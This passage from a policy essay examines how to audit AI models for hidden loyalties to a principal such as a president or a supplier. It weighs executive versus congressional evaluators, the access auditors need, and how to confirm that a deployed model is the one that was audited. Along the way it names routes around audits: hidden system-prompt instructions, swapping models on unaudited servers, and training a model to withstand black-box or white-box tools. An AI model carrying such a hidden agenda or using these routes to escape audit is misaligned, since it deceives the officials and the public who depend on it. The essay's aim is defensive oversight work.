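FAI says that every institution now able to evaluate the leading models belongs to the executive branch, and that their evaluations are classified. The executive branch also has a lot of leverage over developers. In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. The Commerce Department controls export licences for chips, and other agencies enforce antitrust law and decide which products the government may buy.

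As an example of how an administration might use such power, FAI cites the Biden White House's pressure on social media platforms to remove posts it considered misinformation. Lower courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed them in *Murthy v. Missouri* because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The example shows that governments do press technology companies, but some of that pressure was public, while an official who wanted a secret loyalty would have to ask for it privately.

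Officials might not have to ask a company to bias its model. FAI argues that companies whose profits depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants. A company could train its model to favour the president in the hope of faster approvals, even if nobody in government knew. That would still be a hidden agenda, and an investigator who looked only for an order from the White House would miss it.

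FAI proposes that Congress set up its own evaluator, either in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, or in a new body insulated from the president. The evaluator would have legal authority to test both the models the government uses and their commercial versions, and would report to Congress and publish its results where possible. In another version of the argument, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest a team in an existing congressional agency or a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. They want independent researchers to start auditing the commercial models in the meantime.

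A congressional evaluator would have its own conflicts of interest. The president's party may control Congress, and legislators might not want to discover that a model favours them. FAI itself warns that evaluators can also use their testing access to shape a model, and this would apply to an evaluator that answers to Congress. The proposal is still an improvement, because Congress doesn't award the contracts or export licences that the companies need, and a principal would find it harder to control two evaluators than one.

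The executive also includes actors with different interests. A new president, for example, would have every reason to look for a model loyal to their predecessor. The prospect of that search would be a useful deterrent, but the search would come too late if the model had already helped someone stay in power. A model loyal to whoever holds the presidency might also suit the successor.

Security is a more practical difficulty. Each additional organisation that holds a model's weights gives people another opportunity to steal or tamper with them, and inspecting military systems may reveal secret operations. Auditors with security clearances could reduce the risk by working on government premises without taking copies away, but they might then be able to publish only part of what they found. Testing the commercial version instead would avoid much of the risk, but it would miss any loyalty planted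 only in the government's version.

Keeping test questions confidential makes it harder for someone planting a hidden agenda to prepare a model for them, but this does not necessarily justify keeping the whole process secret. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had reviewed its framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it. In a September letter from a coalition of advocates, ARI (2026) urged President Trump to release it. An evaluator could publish which principals it considered, what access it had and who received the results without revealing its test questions. The public could then at least see whether anyone had checked for loyalty to the president.

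FAI is too optimistic about audits when it suggests that a company under pressure could truthfully reply that nobody could insert a hidden loyalty without detection. In Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits, the auditors almost always missed a narrow loyalty, even when they knew the principal. White-box tools have a better record, but auditors have not shown that they can reliably catch a loyalty planted by someone who prepared for those tools. The company could more honestly reply that detection was possible and would have severe consequences, which might be enough to discourage an official who was merely tempted.

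### What the auditor must be able to see

FAI cites an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden objective into a model. The auditors who found it all had access to the weights and training data, and the team that could only question the model failed. One team's failure is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the other black-box audits. A right to audit the contract adviser would therefore achieve little if auditors could only question it through the ministry's chat window.

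Each kind of explanation requires a different type of access.

| Explanation to check | What the auditor needs | What would undermine the check |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a ranking | Permission to edit bids and rerun the adviser thousands of times | The contractor knows which bids are tests |
| Self-report | Private questioning, control over the whole prompt and a copy to retrain | The contractor adds hidden instructions |
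| Reasoning trace | Full traces, a way to switch reasoning off and records of how the contractor graded it | The auditor receives only summaries |
| Simplified model or list of influential inputs | All past bids and rankings, and the right to choose new cases | The contractor selects the cases |
| Description drawn from activations | Weights, computing power and, for some methods, a clean starting model | The starting model already has the agenda |

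The auditor should also have the training data and the contractor's internal correspondence, which might show who requested any altered rankings. Neither the GDPR nor Article 86 would give a losing bidder this access, but the ministry could make it a condition of buying the adviser. The ministry would have to do this before signing, while the contractor still wanted the sale.

The contractor might give the auditor clean data and say it had used nothing else. An independent laboratory could test this by repeating the fine-tuning from the same starting model with the same settings. If the result differed from the adviser by more than small rounding errors, the contractor would have to explain why. This is feasible for a few thousand old tenders, but repeating the entire training of a leading model would be extremely expensive.

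### Checking that the deployed model is the audited one

The easiest safeguard is for the ministry to run the audited file on its own computers and check the file's cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, before each use. Changing even one weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The auditor must calculate the original hash from the weights it tested, not copy it from the contractor's paperwork.

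A matching hash doesn't prove that the whole system is the same. The contractor could leave the weights alone and add a line to the system prompt telling the adviser to favour the supplier, or add software that sends large tenders to a different model. So the audit should also cover the system prompt, search tools and other software, and the ministry should check hashes of all of them.

If the contractor runs the adviser on its own servers, it can report the correct hash while using another model. Some chips can produce a signed statement of which software and weights they have loaded. This makes substitution harder, but the ministry has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the hardware's security and the software that requests the statement. It also has to know that its bids go to that chip.

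The ministry can add a check that doesn't depend on the contractor's servers. After each award, an independent laboratory could run the same bids through its copy of the audited adviser and compare the results. If the contractor substituted another model in 1% of tenders, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those tenders. But if it did so only for the largest contract among 5,000, the sample would have a 6% chance of including that contract. Replaying a tender mainly takes computing time, so the ministry should have all of them replayed.

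The two runs may differ for innocent reasons, such as the model's usual randomness and differences in how chips round numbers. The contractor should record each run's random settings and the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers. The laboratory can then check whether its copy assigns nearly the same probabilities, which is more informative than checking whether both runs chose the same winner.

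Every update creates a new model to check. If the contractor sends a security fix the day before a major tender, the ministry should keep using the audited version or have officials score the bids themselves until the auditor has examined the new one.
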